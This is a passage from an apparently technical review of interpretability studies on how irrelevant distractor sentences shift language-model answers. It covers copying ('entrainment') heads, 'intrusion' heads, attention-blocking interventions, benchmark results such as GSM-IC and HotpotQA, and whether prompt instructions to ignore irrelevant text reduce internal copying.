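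Their search also had a different objective, which compared the probability that the model would repeat the whole context sentence with the probability of the answer it gives without context. Once the model preferred its own answer, switching off more heads brought little further gain. Another term in the loss penalized changes to the model's predictions on prompts without context. Both features should discourage the overshooting seen with the margin-based search.

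These are the averages over the six models. Entrainment is the increase in the sentence's log-probability per token, and the last two columns give changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | – | – |
| Random heads | 2.01 | −4.1 | −1.8 |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | −2.3 | +3.8 |
| Heads found for the relation | 0.05 | −6.8 | +1.4 |

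For a six-token sentence, halving the log-probability increase cuts the rise in the sentence's probability from about 180,000-fold to about 780-fold.

Switching off the heads found for each relation removed nearly all of the entrainment, but it reduced accuracy on ordinary questions three times as much and restored less accuracy when there was a distractor. Less copying evidently doesn't guarantee more right answers, because switching off the heads also removes something necessary for answering correctly.

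The base version of Gemma-2-9B did worse than the averages suggest. Turning off the shared heads lowered its accuracy without context by 8.7 points, compared with 4.6 for random heads. With context, its accuracy rose only from 7.8% to 9.3%, even though entrainment fell by about half.

Intervening on Liu and Chu's shared heads removed about half of the entrainment, while intervening on Zheng and Shi's more than restored the lost margin. The sizes of the sets may explain much of the difference. Liu and Chu's shared heads were 2% to 4% of the total, or about 20 to 40 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and Zheng and Shi's top 20 and top 40 heads restored 21% and 72% of the lost margin. The two measures aren't equivalent, but both results suggest that a few dozen shared heads account for a substantial part of the effect and that the rest is spread more widely.

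The evidence suggests that heads that promote distractors do so for more than one relation, rather than forming separate copying circuits for capitals, colors and companies. But searches on a particular relation find additional heads that matter more for that relation. Some of those may help the model recall capitals or colors in general, which would explain why switching them off lowers accuracy more.

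### An effect on the output does not show what a head reads

It is tempting to describe entrainment heads as the heads that read the distractor and copy it into the answer. The search can't establish this, because its loss depends only on the model's output. A head could earn its place in the set in several other ways:

- It could promote wrong answers of the right kind, such as capitals, whether or not one is in the prompt.
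- It could direct other heads' attention, as the inhibition heads do in the name circuit.
- It could carry information to a word in the middle of the prompt, from which another head reads it.

The capital heads lowered the wrong city's logit even without a distractor, so the first of these probably applies to some of them. Zheng and Shi's results suggest the same. Their table of harm to prompts without a distractor lists −0.99 logits for the shared heads, meaning that switching them off widened the margin by about one logit. With a distractor, the margin widened by 4.9 logits, compared with an average loss of 3.86. This overshoot of about one logit is close to the widening seen without a distractor.

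A study of layers rather than heads suggests that the second possibility is realistic too. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) investigates how Qwen3-8B copies a name when the name is the right answer. The study used 100 names, such as "Einstein" and "Emily Dickinson", in five prompts. One prompt gives the name printed on a badge and then asks for that name.

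They first let the model attend to the name in only one run of consecutive layers. When this run was in the first half of the model's 36 layers, the model never produced the name. Runs of 12 layers in the second half could restore almost full performance. Consistent with this, blocking attention to the name in eight consecutive layers at a time reduced performance most just past the middle of the model and near the end, and very little around layer 24. Two separate groups of late layers therefore seem to do most of the copying.

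He and his colleagues then let the last position attend to the name in every layer, but blocked the other words in the prompt from attending to it. This should have made little difference if copying only required a late head to attend to the name. Instead, the model often failed to give the exact name. Almost half the time it gave another name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompts, it frequently gave a wrong name or no name at all, because the late layers now attended much less to the right name.

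For those two prompts, letting the other words attend to the name again in just two layers, such as layers 5 and 6, substantially improved exact copying. Yet those words mostly did not contain the name. When He and colleagues blocked only the last position from attending directly to the name, almost all the answers were wrong. The early layers seem to help the late ones find the name without passing it on. However, the model could sometimes recover the name from a description closely tied to the person, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein".

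If distractors work in the same way, a head in layer 5 could be important for copying "Tokyo" even if its output at the end of the prompt never directly raises the probability of "Tokyo". Zheng and Shi set a head's output to zero at every position, so zeroing this head would reduce the copying, and their search could select it. But He and colleagues studied only one model, and the names in their prompts were the answers to the questions. A model may attend to a name differently when the question is about something else.

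In a more limited intervention, Zheng and Shi took 100 prompts with a distractor and replaced the shared heads' outputs at the last position with their outputs from the same prompts without the distractor. This recovered 60% of the lost margin, both by raising the correct answer's logit and by lowering the distractor's. Replacing the outputs of rarely found heads recovered only 6.5%. The distractor therefore changes the shared heads' outputs at the position where the model produces its answer, and this change accounts for much of the lost margin.

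Even so, a head's output can change because of what it receives from earlier layers, without the head reading the distractor. Zheng and Shi acknowledge that switching off heads doesn't fully show how the model arrives at the correct answer or the distractor. A direct test would block only each entrainment head's attention to the distractor. Another would keep a head's attention fixed, replace the word it reads, and check whether its output changes to match. Kukreja and colleagues ran this second test on copying heads that they had selected by what the heads write, and found that the output changed to match the new word.

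They also ranked heads by a score that combines attention to irrelevant text with a loss of direct support for the correct answer, and called the highest-scoring ones intrusion heads. None of the top 20 was among the entrainment heads.

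## Is copying the reason the correct answer loses?

Copying explains how a distractor's words become more likely, but not why "Computers are useful" lowers the logit of "Berlin", since a head can promote "Computers" without lowering the logit of "Berlin". One possible reason for the drop is that the distractor draws attention away from the relevant text.

### Attention in right and wrong answers

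Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Thinking attended more to distractors when it answered wrongly, which is consistent with this. But the right and wrong answers came from different problems. In a separate test, they found that distractors resembling the question lower accuracy and lengthen the model's reasoning, so a confusing distractor might cause both the extra attention and the error.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, measured attention to the relevant text as well. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct questions with 20 documents each, only one of which contained the answer. They then ranked the model's 672 attention heads by how much they attended to that document while the model wrote its answer, and called the top ones contextual heads. When the model was right, the top head gave 29% of its attention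 to the relevant document and 12.5% to the irrelevant document it attended to most. On questions that the model could answer from the relevant document alone but got wrong with all 20, those shares were 10.6% and 20.2%.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found a similar relationship in 126,473 trials on five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt stated a secret code, such as the code of the river, and asked for it later. The attention left on that statement explained 35–58% of the variation in how much probability the right code lost, while prompt length explained 2–8%. Nearly all the loss came from statements that gave a different code for the same thing, and such statements are relevant to the question. In prompts without such a contradiction, the losses were small and attention explained only 2–10% of the variation.

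The softmax function makes this competition steep. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, distinguish easy distractors from hard ones, which are on the question's topic but don't contain the answer. If a share *p* of the distractors are hard, their formula is:

> attention on the relevant passage = 1 / (1 + (1 − p) × E + p × H + O)

E is the weight the distractors would have, relative to the relevant passage, if they were all easy. H is their weight if they were all hard, and O is the weight of any other text. Because H is much larger than E, the first few hard distractors cause most of the loss of attention on the relevant passage. In an illustration with 100 distractors, making 10 of them hard cuts that attention by 76%.

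### Why attention weights don't show the cause

An attention weight measures how much a head reads from a position, but the head's effect also depends on what is at that position, how the head transforms it and what later layers do with the result. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews two experiments from 2019 that support this. Jain and Wallace found very different attention patterns that led to the same predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing the tokens with the most attention often changed little, while removing tokens with little attention sometimes ruined the result.

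In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) directly increased models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation marks by 16–24%, because their other experiments suggested that these tokens help models use context. Predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B, and gains and losses roughly canceled out in OPT-1.3B. However, Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only at short distances.

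Zhu and colleagues had more success by raising attention to the relevant document in the top 20 contextual heads, which increased accuracy from 59% to 91.6%. When they lowered it, accuracy fell to 32%, close to the 27.6% the model scored without the document. These results show that the heads affect accuracy. But 91.6% is higher than the 84.7% the model scored when given only the relevant document, so the intervention did more than undo the distraction. It used a label to single out the relevant document, which could help even without distractors.

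They also trained vectors, called focus directions, that steer these heads towards relevant text without a label. These raised accuracy to 67.1%. Most of the extra attention to relevant text came from the first tokens of the prompt, where heads tend to put attention not used elsewhere. The model improved even though attention to the irrelevant documents did not fall.

### How much support the answer loses

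In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues looked for the cause by intervening on individual heads in five base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions. The distractors were either short sentences or Wikipedia paragraphs of about 100 tokens. They left out any paragraph that mentioned the subject or the answer. For factual questions, the table shows the average change in the correct answer's logit and in its lead over its strongest rival.

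| Model | Logit, short sentence | Logit, long paragraph | Lead, short sentence | Lead, long paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −1.88 | −0.28 | −1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −1.57 | −0.11 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | −0.48 | +0.33 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.53 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −1.72 | −0.32 | −1.26 |

A lower logit for the right answer is not always a problem, because the logits of competing answers can fall too. In Llama-3.1-8B, a short sentence lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45, but the strongest competing answer's logit fell almost as much. In Qwen2.5-7B, short sentences even helped.

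The models seemed to keep their information about the subject. The multilayer perceptrons add related facts at the position of a word like "Germany", and Kukreja and colleagues found this process practically unchanged after an irrelevant sentence. Middle-layer attention heads that retrieve answers from the context placed only about 1% of their attention on unrelated text, compared with 19–27% on an answer in a suitable sentence.

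The damage was nevertheless visible in the middle layers. At the last position, Kukreja and colleagues replaced the outputs of all attention heads in the middle third of each model with those from a run without the distractor. This restored 41–90% of the lost logit in every model except Qwen2.5-7B, where it restored nothing after a long paragraph. But stopping the same heads from attending to the distractor raised the logit by at most 0.17. Most of the change in their outputs must therefore have come from elsewhere, such as the words of the question, which earlier layers had already processed together with the distractor.

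### Tests of parroting

Kukreja and colleagues then tested whether heads copy irrelevant words without the cue that induction needs. In each model, they picked ten heads whose outputs pointed towards the words they read. The first test separates what a head reads from where it attends:

1. They take two prompts that are identical except for one word.
2. They save the value that a head reads at that word's position in the second prompt.
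3. They insert this value into the first prompt's run and hold the head's attention weights fixed.

The heads' outputs shifted from the original word towards the replacement more than the outputs of control heads did. Because the attention weights stayed the same, the change of word must have caused the shift.

In a prompt of the form A B … A, an induction head uses the repeated A as a cue to find B. In the second test, Kukreja and colleagues removed this cue by replacing only the first A with a different token. Induction heads then kept at most 4% of their direct support for B, while the copying heads kept 7–26%. Most of the copying in these prompts therefore depended on the cue, and parroting is the copying that remained without it.

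When a distractor contains several content words, a head can promote a mixture of them, weighted by its attention to each. Kukreja and colleagues found evidence of this in two to seven of the ten copying heads in each model. The mixture was only a small part of the heads' outputs. Its cosine similarity to them was between 0.03 and 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match.

In a test of whether copying lowers the correct answer's logit, stopping eight copying heads in each model from reading the distractor changed that logit by between −0.01 and +0.11. The largest gain, in Pythia-6.9B, was about a fifth of the drop caused by a short distractor sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the drop was 1.45 logits, the gain was zero. Switching the heads off completely lowered the logit slightly in four of the five models.

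This is good evidence that these heads do not cause the loss of support for the right answer. Other copying heads might, and the test doesn't measure how much copying helps the distractor's own words.

### Intrusion heads

Kukreja and colleagues next searched for heads by the loss of support itself. They gave each head an intrusion score:

> intrusion score = average of [a × max(0, D without distractor − D with distractor)]

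Here *a* is the share of the head's attention from the last position that goes to the distractor, and D is the head's direct contribution to the correct answer's logit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head puts 30% of its attention on the distractor and its contribution to "Berlin" falls from 2 to 1.4. Its score on this prompt is 0.3 × (2 − 1.4) = 0.18. A head that strongly promotes "Computers" but contributes as much to "Berlin" as before scores zero.

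The score guarantees that the top heads support the right answer less when there is a distractor, at least on the prompts used to choose them, but it doesn't determine where the loss comes from. Kukreja and colleagues therefore split each head's output into P, the part it reads from the distractor, and U, the part it reads from everything else, such as the words of the question. They used 20 high-scoring heads in each model, leaving out the heads most important for finding answers in helpful context. The table shows how a short distractor changed these heads' combined direct support on questions not used in the search.

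| Model | Right answer, from P | Right answer, from U | Distractor's words, total | Share of that total from P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | −0.06 | +0.29 | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.01 | −0.06 | +0.28 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.07 | −0.32 | +2.32 | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.00 | −0.66 | +2.21 | 68% |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.04 | −2.91 | +7.08 | 74% |

In these heads, at least, the information read from the distractor promoted its words, such as "Computers", but did almost nothing to suppress the right answer, "Berlin", directly. The right answer lost support because U became weaker.

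The distractor's words still gained more than the right answer lost in all five models. What the heads read directly from the distractor accounts for more than four-fifths of the narrowing of the gap between the two in Qwen2.5-7B and just over half in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL, but less than half in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The narrowing matters little if the distractor's word starts far behind the right answer, as "Computers" does when the question asks for a capital.

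Some of the loss in U also has little to do with irrelevance. When Kukreja and colleagues compared the distractor with neutral filler of exactly the same length, the distractor still promoted its own words, but the loss of support for the right answer shrank. That loss remained clear only for long paragraphs in Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-2 XL. In the other cases, almost any text before the question seems to have a similar effect.

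In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, U weakened even though the question's words lost at most about one percentage point of the heads' attention. The distractor received 9–10%, nearly all of it taken from the marker at the start of the prompt. The information the heads read from the question must therefore have changed. In Mistral-7B, two-thirds of the added support for the distractor's words came from U, which suggests that earlier layers had already carried information about the distractor into the question.

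Copying could thus still contribute to the correct answer's loss at an earlier stage. Kukreja and colleagues tested one route, in which copying heads write to the last position and so change the intrusion heads' queries. Removing this influence changed the log-probability of the correct answer by at most 0.005. They did not run the same test for copying into the words of the question.

The intrusion heads' outputs cause part of the drop in the right answer's logit. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, replacing the outputs of the top 20 intrusion heads with outputs from a run without the distractor reversed 18–24% of the drop. Replacing the outputs of 20 other heads from the same layers reversed 6–7%. Most of the drop in these two models therefore comes from other parts of the network. The intrusion heads accounted for more of it in GPT-2 XL, where the same replacement reversed 93% when the distractor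 was a short sentence and 32% when it was a long paragraph.

### Are they different from entrainment heads?

None of the top 20 intrusion heads is among the 36 entrainment heads for country capitals, but this is weak evidence of a separate mechanism. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, would share 0.7 heads on average and none about half the time. Among the top 100 intrusion heads, five are entrainment heads, compared with 3.5 expected by chance.

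The positions of the heads are better evidence. Of the 20 intrusion heads, 17 are in the last third of the model, compared with only 3 of the 36 entrainment heads. But Kukreja and colleagues compared them in one model, using the heads for one relation. Using the 80 shared heads that Zheng and Shi found across 19 relations would be a better test.

### What blocking attention does to a head

Switching an intrusion head off would remove U as well as P, and U still supports the right answer. Kukreja and colleagues instead blocked the heads' attention from the last position to the distractor. The head's original output is P + U. Blocking removes P, and softmax divides the head's attention among the remaining positions. Their combined share rises from 1 − *a* to 1, so U becomes U / (1 − *a*). Subtracting the original output gives:

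> change in output = −P + [a / (1 − a)] × U

If the distractor had 30% of the head's attention, *a* is 0.3, and blocking makes U stronger by *a* / (1 − *a*) = 0.3 / 0.7, or about 43%. Suppose U adds 1.4 logits to "Beijing" and P adds 1 logit to "Tokyo". After blocking, the head adds 2 logits to "Beijing" and none to "Tokyo", so its contribution to the margin rises from 0.4 to 2.

The formula assumes that the head's inputs stay the same, but they may change if heads in earlier layers are also blocked. Blocking also strengthens everything in U, including any support for the distractor that earlier layers have carried into the question. The heads in the experiment gave short distractors 9–25% of their attention on average, which corresponds to a boost of about 10–33%.

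Kukreja and colleagues tested the two parts of the change separately. Removing P accounted for most of the drop in the distractor's logit, while strengthening U increased the heads' direct support for the right answer. Together, the two parts had a small effect on factual questions. With short distractors, the right answer's probability rose by a relative 8% or so in GPT-2 XL, 3% in Pythia-6.9B and 1% or less in the others. With long paragraphs, it rose by 32% in GPT-2 XL but fell by 2% in Llama-3.1-8B.

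When the context contained the answer, blocking these heads lowered the right answer's probability by at most about 2%, compared with 7–17% for blocking heads that specialize in retrieving answers.

### Results on four benchmarks

The effect on accuracy was much larger. Kukreja and colleagues used factual questions to choose about ten intrusion heads per model, again leaving out heads that retrieve helpful context, and then blocked those heads on four benchmarks. Two were the arithmetic tests GSM-IC and GSM-DC. The other two were HotpotQA, where the answer requires two passages, and PubMedQA, which asks medical questions about a research abstract. They added irrelevant paragraphs or abstracts to these last two. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each intervention recovered in models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters.

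| Benchmark | About ten heads blocked | Top 20 heads blocked | Final state replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

The top 20 heads include some that also retrieve helpful context, which probably explains why blocking more heads recovered less. When Kukreja and colleagues repeated the search on each benchmark, they found at least nine of the same ten heads. Intrusion heads therefore seem to depend much less on the task than entrainment heads do on the relation.

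For the last column, Kukreja and colleagues replaced, at each step of the answer, the whole residual stream at the last position with its value from a run without the distractor. They did this at layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, when the model had almost finished computing its next token, so recovering the undistracted answer is unsurprising. Like other activation patching, the method is useful only for diagnosis.

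The results behind the average for the ten heads also vary a lot. The GSM-IC figure comes from two models. Blocking raised Llama-3.1-8B from 47% to 59%, compared with 64% without a distractor, and Mistral-7B from 38% to 51%, compared with 66%. For PubMedQA, an appendix gives a recovery of 45.3% instead of 63.3% when all three interventions are compared on the same conditions. Using the lower figure would reduce the overall average to about 52%.

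HotpotQA shows how uneven the benefit was:

| Model | No added paragraphs | Four added, before → after blocking | Eight added, before → after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 44% → 44% | 18% → 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 40% → 42% | 24% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 50% → 46% | 22% → 52% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 42% | 32% → 36% | 18% → 38% |

With blocking, all four models did better with eight irrelevant paragraphs than with four, which is hard to explain. Small samples may be part of the reason. The scores without blocking are all even percentages, as they would be with 50 questions, while several scores with blocking are odd. If the scores without blocking do come from 50 questions, their sampling error is roughly 11 to 14 points either way. The accuracy tables also have no results for blocking ten random heads, so they don't show how much of the gain is specific to intrusion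 heads.

The benchmark gains are also hard to reconcile with the results on factual questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, blocking the ten heads raised the right answer's logit by only 0.009 after a short distractor, yet it recovered 71% of the accuracy lost on GSM-IC. The heads may matter more when a model writes a long answer and can attend to the distractor at every step, but the analysis of P and U covers only single-token predictions.

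### When the distractor suggests a possible answer

"Computers" is not a plausible capital, so copying it rarely changes the answer. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) instead added irrelevant sentences to multiple-choice medical exam questions, and each sentence hinted at a particular wrong option. In one question, the patient's aunt mentions that her parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers, and the model switches from "smudge cells" to "teardrop cells".

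With distractors that use a medical term as a joke or metaphor, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 61.7% to 39.2%. The share of answers choosing the option the distractor suggested rose by more, from 17.4% to 45.8%. The distractor's promotion of a wrong answer can therefore explain these errors, but not those after random words, where most of the probability lost by the right answer went elsewhere. Hong and colleagues selected the sentences that most misled another model, so ordinary remarks would do less harm.

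They then compared two remedies in four models. Switching off a fixed set of heads that they had linked to distraction raised average accuracy from 40.8% to 58.8% when the added sentence was distracting. But it lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 32.9% when the sentence hinted at the correct option, because the models had begun to avoid whatever the sentence suggested. Blocking attention to the sentence in every layer and head gave 64.4% accuracy with the distracting sentence and 65.0% with the hint, about the same as with no added sentence.

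*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) also found that the content of competing items matters. Fifteen models read a series of letters and had to report whether each one matched the letter a fixed number of places back. When they missed a match, their most important attention heads had usually still attended to the right letter. Sharpening these heads' attention barely improved the models' ability to tell matches from non-matches. Partly erasing the identity of the other letters from the residual stream produced a median gain about ten times as large.

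### Finding the text to block

The blocking method of Kukreja and colleagues doesn't determine which text is relevant, so the user must already know which part of the prompt to block. When a prompt contained a helpful sentence and an irrelevant one, blocking the intrusion heads' attention to both sentences lowered the probability of the right answer in three of the five models.

Hong and colleagues propose a way to find the distractor. They block each sentence in turn and pick the one that most weakens the model's current answer when blocked. That sentence might describe a key symptom, so they block it only if its internal representation fits poorly with the rest of the case. This raised accuracy by 17 to 23 points in three models and lowered it by about 2 points on questions without a distractor. The method needs about 25 runs of the model per question and works only for multiple choice.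 Choosing the sentence that received the most attention was less reliable, and its accuracy changed by up to 13 points when they moved the distractor within the case.

Blocking attention to irrelevant text can itself lower accuracy in long prompts. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by at least 7.9% when models could not attend to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text, and concludes that length itself is harmful. Liu found that blocking 32,000 tokens of neutral text lowered one small model's score on the secret-code task by 46 points, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it. Liu suggests that the model's training included nothing like the large gap that blocking leaves between the remaining positions.

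Kukreja and colleagues report benchmark results for blocking heads in base models only, whereas most people use models trained to follow instructions. They did compare Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version on factual questions. Six of the ten heads selected in each version were the same, but blocking the selected heads had almost no effect on the right answer's logit in either version.

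## Does an instruction to ignore irrelevant text stop the copying inside the model?

Anyone can add a sentence to a prompt telling the model to ignore irrelevant text, whereas blocking attention requires access to the model's internals. Unlike instruction tuning, this instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so if it reduces copying, it must do so by changing what the model computes during the run.

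### Results on GSM-IC

Shi and colleagues tested adding the sentence "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" to the start of the prompt. They also tried a different solved example, which added Liz's peaches to the problem about Elsa and Anna's apples but left them out of the solution. The table gives micro accuracy for code-davinci-002.

| Prompt | Neither | Instruction | Example with a distractor | Both |
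|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 72.4% | 77.8% | 76.8% | 78.1% |
| Least-to-most | 77.5% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 82.8% |
| Program | 54.4% | 56.7% | 62.2% | 63.2% |

With chain-of-thought prompting, the instruction recovered 5.4 of the 22.6 points lost to distractors, or about a quarter. It also raised the number of problems solved under every distractor from 6 to 15 out of 100. The permission to ignore information seems to account for the gain, because the sentence before it, "Solve grade school math problems", had no significant effect by itself.

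The instruction helped less in other tests. With text-davinci-003 and least-to-most prompting, it raised accuracy only from 76.3% to 76.7%. Shi and colleagues also tested it on questions about football reports from DROP, a reading benchmark whose passages naturally contain irrelevant details, where it added 1.0 to 2.6 points.

An instruction may matter less when the prompt contains more solved examples. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) proved in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* that, under certain assumptions, the influence of an instruction's wording generally has an upper limit that shrinks exponentially as examples are added. The GSM-IC results fit this. With one example in the chain-of-thought prompt, the instruction added 5.4 points on two-step problems and 5.2 on longer ones, but with four examples it added 1.2 points on each. The four examples also included harder problems, which may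 partly explain the smaller gain.

### Newer models

These figures come from models in the GPT-3 family, and no published test appears to have tried the instruction by itself on text models from 2025 or 2026. In the nearest test, Lee and colleagues tried a prompting method designed to help models find and use information in large collections of text. They used three open-weight models and three kinds of distractor. In seven of the nine combinations, the average score changed by no more than 2.2 points. The other two involved DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose score fell from 23.0 to 16.7 with random conversations and rose from 6.3 to 14.4 with hard negatives.

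Jeripity Venkata's tests showed that recent frontier models respond strongly to some instructions, but the instruction in those tests was about a false answer to the question, not irrelevant text.

*Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compared telling a model which image is relevant with removing the irrelevant ones. Models that process both images and text answered a question about one image while also being shown up to five irrelevant images. Five irrelevant images lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 13.1 points. Naming the relevant image in the prompt recovered only 2.3 of those points. When the model itself had picked the right image, removing the others fully restored its accuracy.

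### Rewriting the prompt

System 2 Attention applies the same idea of removal to text. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, use the model twice:

1. The model receives the original prompt with an instruction to rewrite it, keeping only the parts that help with the question.
2. The model answers from the rewritten prompt and no longer has the original.

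*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) reports that their method did better than ordinary prompting on factual questions, math word problems and long-form writing when the prompts contained opinions or irrelevant information.

If the rewriting works, it removes "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" before the model names China's capital, so the model's heads have no "Tokyo" to copy. A better answer therefore doesn't show whether an instruction can limit copying by those heads while the distractor is present. The first step still requires the model to distinguish relevant from irrelevant text. A rewrite could wrongly keep Liz's peaches or drop Anna's apples, and the second step could not correct either mistake.

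### Three ways an instruction could work

A model could answer better in at least three ways while the distractor stays in the prompt. Its attention heads may attend less to the distractor. They may attend to it and copy it as before, while something else in the model outweighs the copying. Or the model may mention the distractor in its written reasoning and dismiss it as irrelevant before answering. Shi and colleagues' prompts all had the model write out its working or a program, so any of the three could explain their accuracy gains.

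In the worst case of the invented example, the distractor left "Beijing" with a logit of 8.5 and "Tokyo" with 9. Suppose an instruction now leads the model to answer "Beijing". The three explanations predict different measurements:

| Explanation | Attention to the distractor | Logit of "Tokyo" | Gain from switching the copying heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads read the distractor less | Falls | Falls from 9 toward 6 | Shrinks |
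| Something outweighs the copying | Stays about the same | Stays at 9 if the change is extra support for "Beijing" | Stays about the same |
| The model sets the distractor aside in writing | High while the model writes about it | May be high at first, but low at the answer | Small at the answer |

The logit of "Tokyo" can't always distinguish the first two explanations. If the copying heads still add 3 logits to "Tokyo" and a later component subtracts 3, the final logit is 6, the same as with no copying. Switching off the copying heads would reveal the copying if the later component kept subtracting 3, because the logit would fall to 3. But a copy-suppression head may act only because "Tokyo" has become likely. Switching off the copying would then stop the suppression too, and the final logit would barely move. Researchers therefore also have to measure what the copying heads write.

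The instruction's position also matters because heads can't attend to later positions. An instruction placed after the sentence about Japan can't change the vectors at that sentence, only how later positions use them. An instruction placed first, as in GSM-IC, could change both the vectors and their later use. Heads might then attend to the distractor as much as before but copy less from it.

### An instruction to ignore a false statement

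The closest evidence from inside a model comes from Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", then told it either to ignore the context or to listen only to it, and asked for the capital of France. Only the instruction changed. For their main analysis, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to follow both instructions.

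They then replaced the attention outputs at the last position with those from the run that had the opposite instruction. Doing this in layers 12 to 16 of the model's 32 was enough to switch the answer. When the answer switched from "Paris" to "London", the probability of "London" stayed low until after layer 24. The middle layers therefore seem to carry the choice between the context and the model's own knowledge, and later layers retrieve the answer accordingly.

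Minder and colleagues found a single direction in the residual stream at layer 16 that could control this choice. When they removed the instruction and set the value along this direction by hand, the model gave the right answer under both settings for 83% of the questions, compared with 95% with the written instruction. The direction also worked in the instruct model without their fine-tuning, with 73% success, well above that model's result with the written instruction.

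This makes it plausible that an instruction can act before the model retrieves an answer, which is closer to the first explanation than to the second. But the experiment did not measure how much the instruction changed individual heads' reading of "London", or whether the logit for "London" stayed higher than it would have been without the false statement. "London" also answers the question, whereas "Tokyo" answers a different one, and a mechanism that chooses between two sources for the same fact may not help with text that doesn't mention that fact.

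### Instructions that forbid a word

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) measures the effect of telling a model not to use a particular word. Rana ran 2,500 prompts through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without such an instruction, for example asking for the capital of France and forbidding "Paris". When given the instruction, the model still used the forbidden word in 5% of samples if the word's probability without the instruction was below 20%, and in 44% if it was at least 80%.

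For the very likely words, attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was almost the same whether the instruction worked (1.2%) or failed (1.1%). The difference between success and failure arose in the last six of the model's 28 layers. The last layer's multilayer perceptron added 9.7 logits to the forbidden word even when the instruction worked, and 12.4 when it failed. Attention in the same layer subtracted 1.2 logits when the instruction worked and 0.8 when it failed.

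This looks more like the second explanation, since some parts of the model still push strongly toward the word and others have to overcome that push. But "Paris" is the correct answer, so much of the push presumably comes from recalling a fact. An instruction might not leave the copying of a distractor equally intact.

Telling a model not to say a particular word can also make that word more likely. This happened in 27% of the prompts where the instruction failed and in 13% of those where it worked. "Do not say Tokyo" adds another "Tokyo" to the prompt, whereas a general instruction to ignore irrelevant information doesn't repeat the word.

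In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) compared prompts that told Llama-3.1-8B to avoid a concept with prompts that simply mentioned it. Average attention to the concept's words was slightly lower with the instruction, but some heads in the middle layers attended to them more, by up to 6.8 percentage points. Ramnauth and Scassellati could still detect the concept in the model's internal vectors, although this alone doesn't show that the concept affected the output.

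*Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) tested how every attention head in Llama 3 8B Instruct affects forbidden words. Most had almost no effect, but a few raised or lowered the word's logit by up to 4. Evidently, some heads can promote a word while others in the same model suppress it, as the second explanation requires.

### Mentioning a distractor is not the same as dismissing it

In the GSM-IC problem about Maria's soap, code-davinci-002's wrong chain-of-thought answer repeated the whole sentence about the neighbor's shampoo without dismissing it.

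*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that process images. Wrong answers mentioned the distractor much more often than right ones, and models trained to reason mentioned it more often than their base models. When the models failed, they often treated the distractor as evidence in their reasoning. To support the third explanation, researchers would have to show that the model rejected the distractor in its reasoning and that this rejection changed the answer.

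### A test with Tokyo and Beijing

No published study appears to have measured how an instruction to ignore irrelevant text changes the copying of that text inside a model. The main experiments of Niu and colleagues, Liu and Chu and Kukreja and colleagues do not include such an instruction, but researchers could repeat their measurements with one:

1. Run "The capital of China is" with and without the sentence about Japan. Do this with no instruction, with an instruction to ignore irrelevant information, and with an equally long instruction about something else, such as spelling. The last version is needed because any extra text can draw attention away from the distractor.
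2. For each version, calculate the entrainment of "Tokyo" and the change in the logit of "Beijing".
3. Record how much the entrainment heads attend to the sentence about Japan and how strongly their outputs point toward "Tokyo".
4. Switch these heads off and measure how much the margin widens. Subtract the widening that also occurs without the sentence about Japan, since Zheng and Shi's results suggest that it could be about one logit.
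5. Save the heads' outputs from the run with the ignore instruction and insert them into the run without it. If the margin improves as much as it did with the instruction, a change in these heads' outputs is enough to explain the benefit.

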